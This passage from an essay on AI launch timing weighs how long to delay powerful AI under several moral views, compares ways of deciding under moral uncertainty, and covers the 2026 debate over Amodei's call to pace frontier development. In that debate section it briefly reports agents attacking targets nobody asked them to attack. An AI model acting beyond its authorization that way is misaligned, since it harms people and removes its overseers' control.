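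Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model by adding growth that doesn't depend on AI and by letting people make AI safer through pauses and investment. Both changes bring the model closer to the choice between an interim and direct launch. The planner no longer has to choose between AI and stagnation, and can pause now to use a safer AI later.

Jones's question also applies to the task-limited AI itself. If each year of its use carries a 1% risk of an irreversible disaster, the total risk is almost 10% over ten years and about a third over 40. Operators who use it mainly to make rich countries richer should stop early, while those who use it to save lives have a better reason to continue. But unlike the planner, operators can't simply turn it off if it also holds back every other dangerous AI.

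### The views side by side

A suffering-focused view needs its own stopping rule, because success is not the main thing at stake. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a launch leads to a future full of new suffering, and research cuts that chance by 10% a year. If the bad future would contain as much suffering as a thousand years of the present world, the best wait is about seven years. If it would contain as much as a million years, the best wait is about 73. (This assumes that the interim is safe and that a launch would otherwise end today's suffering.)

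The lengths in this table are rough, and most of them depend on invented rates of progress, but they show where the views separate:

| What someone cares about most | What counts as loss | What ends the wait | Rough length |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now, counted equally | Deaths before the launch | The death rate exceeds the growth in the chance of success | Months to about 20 years |
| People alive now, with priority for the old and sick | Deaths of those least able to wait | The same test, at their higher death rate | Months to about ten years |
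| Everyone who might ever live | Permanent loss of the long-term future | The yearly danger exceeds the growth in the chance of success | About 40 years, or centuries if learning is slow and the world is very safe |
| A future based on good values | Irreversible mistakes about what is valuable | Better understanding no longer repays the danger | Decades to thousands of years, or a few years if fast emulated minds do the thinking |
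| Reducing suffering | Suffering now and the chance of far more later | Research stops making the worst futures much less likely | About seven to 70 years |
| Ending unjust arrangements | Injustice that continues and power that becomes harder to remove | A vote, or the end of the operators' mandate | A few years at a time |

On nearly all of these views, a short wait is easy to justify while safety research is moving fast, even though their answers range from "months" to "thousands of years". When the research slows down, someone who cares about people alive now should launch, while someone who cares about everyone who might ever live can still justify waiting for small improvements.

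### Deciding without knowing which view is right

Many people find more than one of these views plausible. They could compare plans by calculating expected value across views. For each plan, they would multiply its value according to each view by the probability that the view is right, then add up the results.

Suppose a decision-maker is choosing between a 19-year and a 38-year wait, with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year. If she chose the longer wait, about 500 million fewer of the people alive today would reach the good future. On an impersonal view with a hazard of 0.1% a year, the longer wait would raise the chance of success from about 91% to 95%. If the future could contain 10^23 people, that increase is worth about 4 × 10^21 lives. Even if she gives the impersonal view only a one-in-a-million chance of being right, its expected gain is still several million times the loss to people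 alive now, so in practice she would always act as though the impersonal view were true.

Some people accept this result. Others think it wrong for a theory to decide every choice just because more is at stake if it is true. It is also unclear whether the two numbers can be measured on the same scale. On a person-affecting view, someone who never exists hasn't lost anything, so there may be no fact about how many of those missing lives equal one death.

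One way around the problem is to rescale the views so that the gap between the best and worst plan counts equally on each. If the choice is between launching now, waiting 19 years and waiting 38, the 19-year wait then comes out best as long as she gives the person-affecting view more than about a 30% chance of being right. It scores well because it is ideal on one view and nearly ideal on the other. But the result depends on which plans are compared, since adding a terrible plan that nobody would choose can change the scale and therefore which plan comes out best.

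A moral parliament gives each moral view seats in proportion to its probability of being right, instead of adding up the stakes. If a decision-maker thinks the person-affecting view is 60% likely to be right and the impersonal view 40%, they get 60 and 40 delegates. Delegates get no extra seats for claiming that 10^23 lives are at stake. In a simple majority vote, the 60 person-affecting delegates would choose a 19-year interim, and the other 40 would have no influence on the outcome. But delegates can bargain, especially if each side's chance of winning a vote equals its share of the seats.

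The delegates could strike an obvious bargain: wait longer, but use the task-limited AI to save more lives in the meantime. If it halved the death rate, the best wait on the person-affecting view would rise from 19 years to about 25. The impersonal delegates would get a safer launch, and the person-affecting delegates would see fewer people die. The parliament's weakness is that a view with few seats may still be right. Its delegates could then lose every vote, and humanity could suffer an enormous loss because hardly anyone had believed the view.

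Both methods need probabilities for moral views, which are even harder to estimate than probabilities of disaster. Someone who chooses those moral probabilities to fit a launch date they already prefer will learn nothing from either method.

### The 2026 debate about a year or two

The public argument about slowing AI down concerns much shorter delays. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, called on AI companies to improve their systems more slowly. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if people spent that time on alignment research. He was convinced because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because a swarm of agents from Anthropic's rival OpenAI had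 attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

Amodei saw little point in a pause in 2023, when models were so weak that studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now regards current models as an almost endless source of insight. His view is close to the idea of a safety windfall, and both imply that a year of delay is worth more once researchers have something realistic to study. He wants to use the time for work such as better testing, more careful operations and research into what happens inside AI models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

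Amodei also described the harm that delay could do. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. About 62 million people die each year, so if AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, a two-year delay would mean about 62 million more deaths. The real figure would probably be lower, because Amodei wants to slow progress, not stop it, and doctors could keep using existing AI.

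Even someone who cares only about people alive now should accept the delay if their estimate of its benefit is even roughly right. At the present death rate, a two-year delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success from 50% to just under 51%. If the risk of failure starts at only 10%, the delay has to reduce it to about 8.6%.

Getting the delay is harder. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that their governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that bringing in evaluators is the only part Anthropic promised to do on its own, and that doing so isn't a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that several rival company heads supported Amodei, but that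 President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) argued that the chance of disaster from AI depends on how people build and govern it, and so rejected the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that this time he attached numbers to his proposal. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that requires 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can check the original start date, and that the company itself decides which research counts as safety work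 and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, could hardly find words for how inadequate he thought the 14-day waiting periods were. If six more generations of models separate today's systems from extremely dangerous ones, the waiting periods would add only 84 days. He had already compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop, and he now thought 85 would have been fairer than 50. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it.

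Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagreed about the length of the interim. He doesn't think anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align a superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI's help, and expects making the risk very small to take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that. He therefore wants an immediate pause in AI research while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, development would resume, but as slowly as possible without losing. He quotes Amodei's opposing view that a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first.

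Binder's rule helps separate disagreement about safety research from disagreement about rivals. Suppose, optimistically, that the risk is 20% and safety work halves it every year. If nobody else could launch, the best wait for people alive now would be about four years, which is longer than the year or two Amodei hopes for. If there were also a 5% chance each year that a rival's AI would cause a catastrophe, the best wait would be less than a year and a half. If the risk instead started at 90% and fell by 10% a year, the best wait would be about 25 years if no rival could launch, and about nine if rivals added the same 5% danger.
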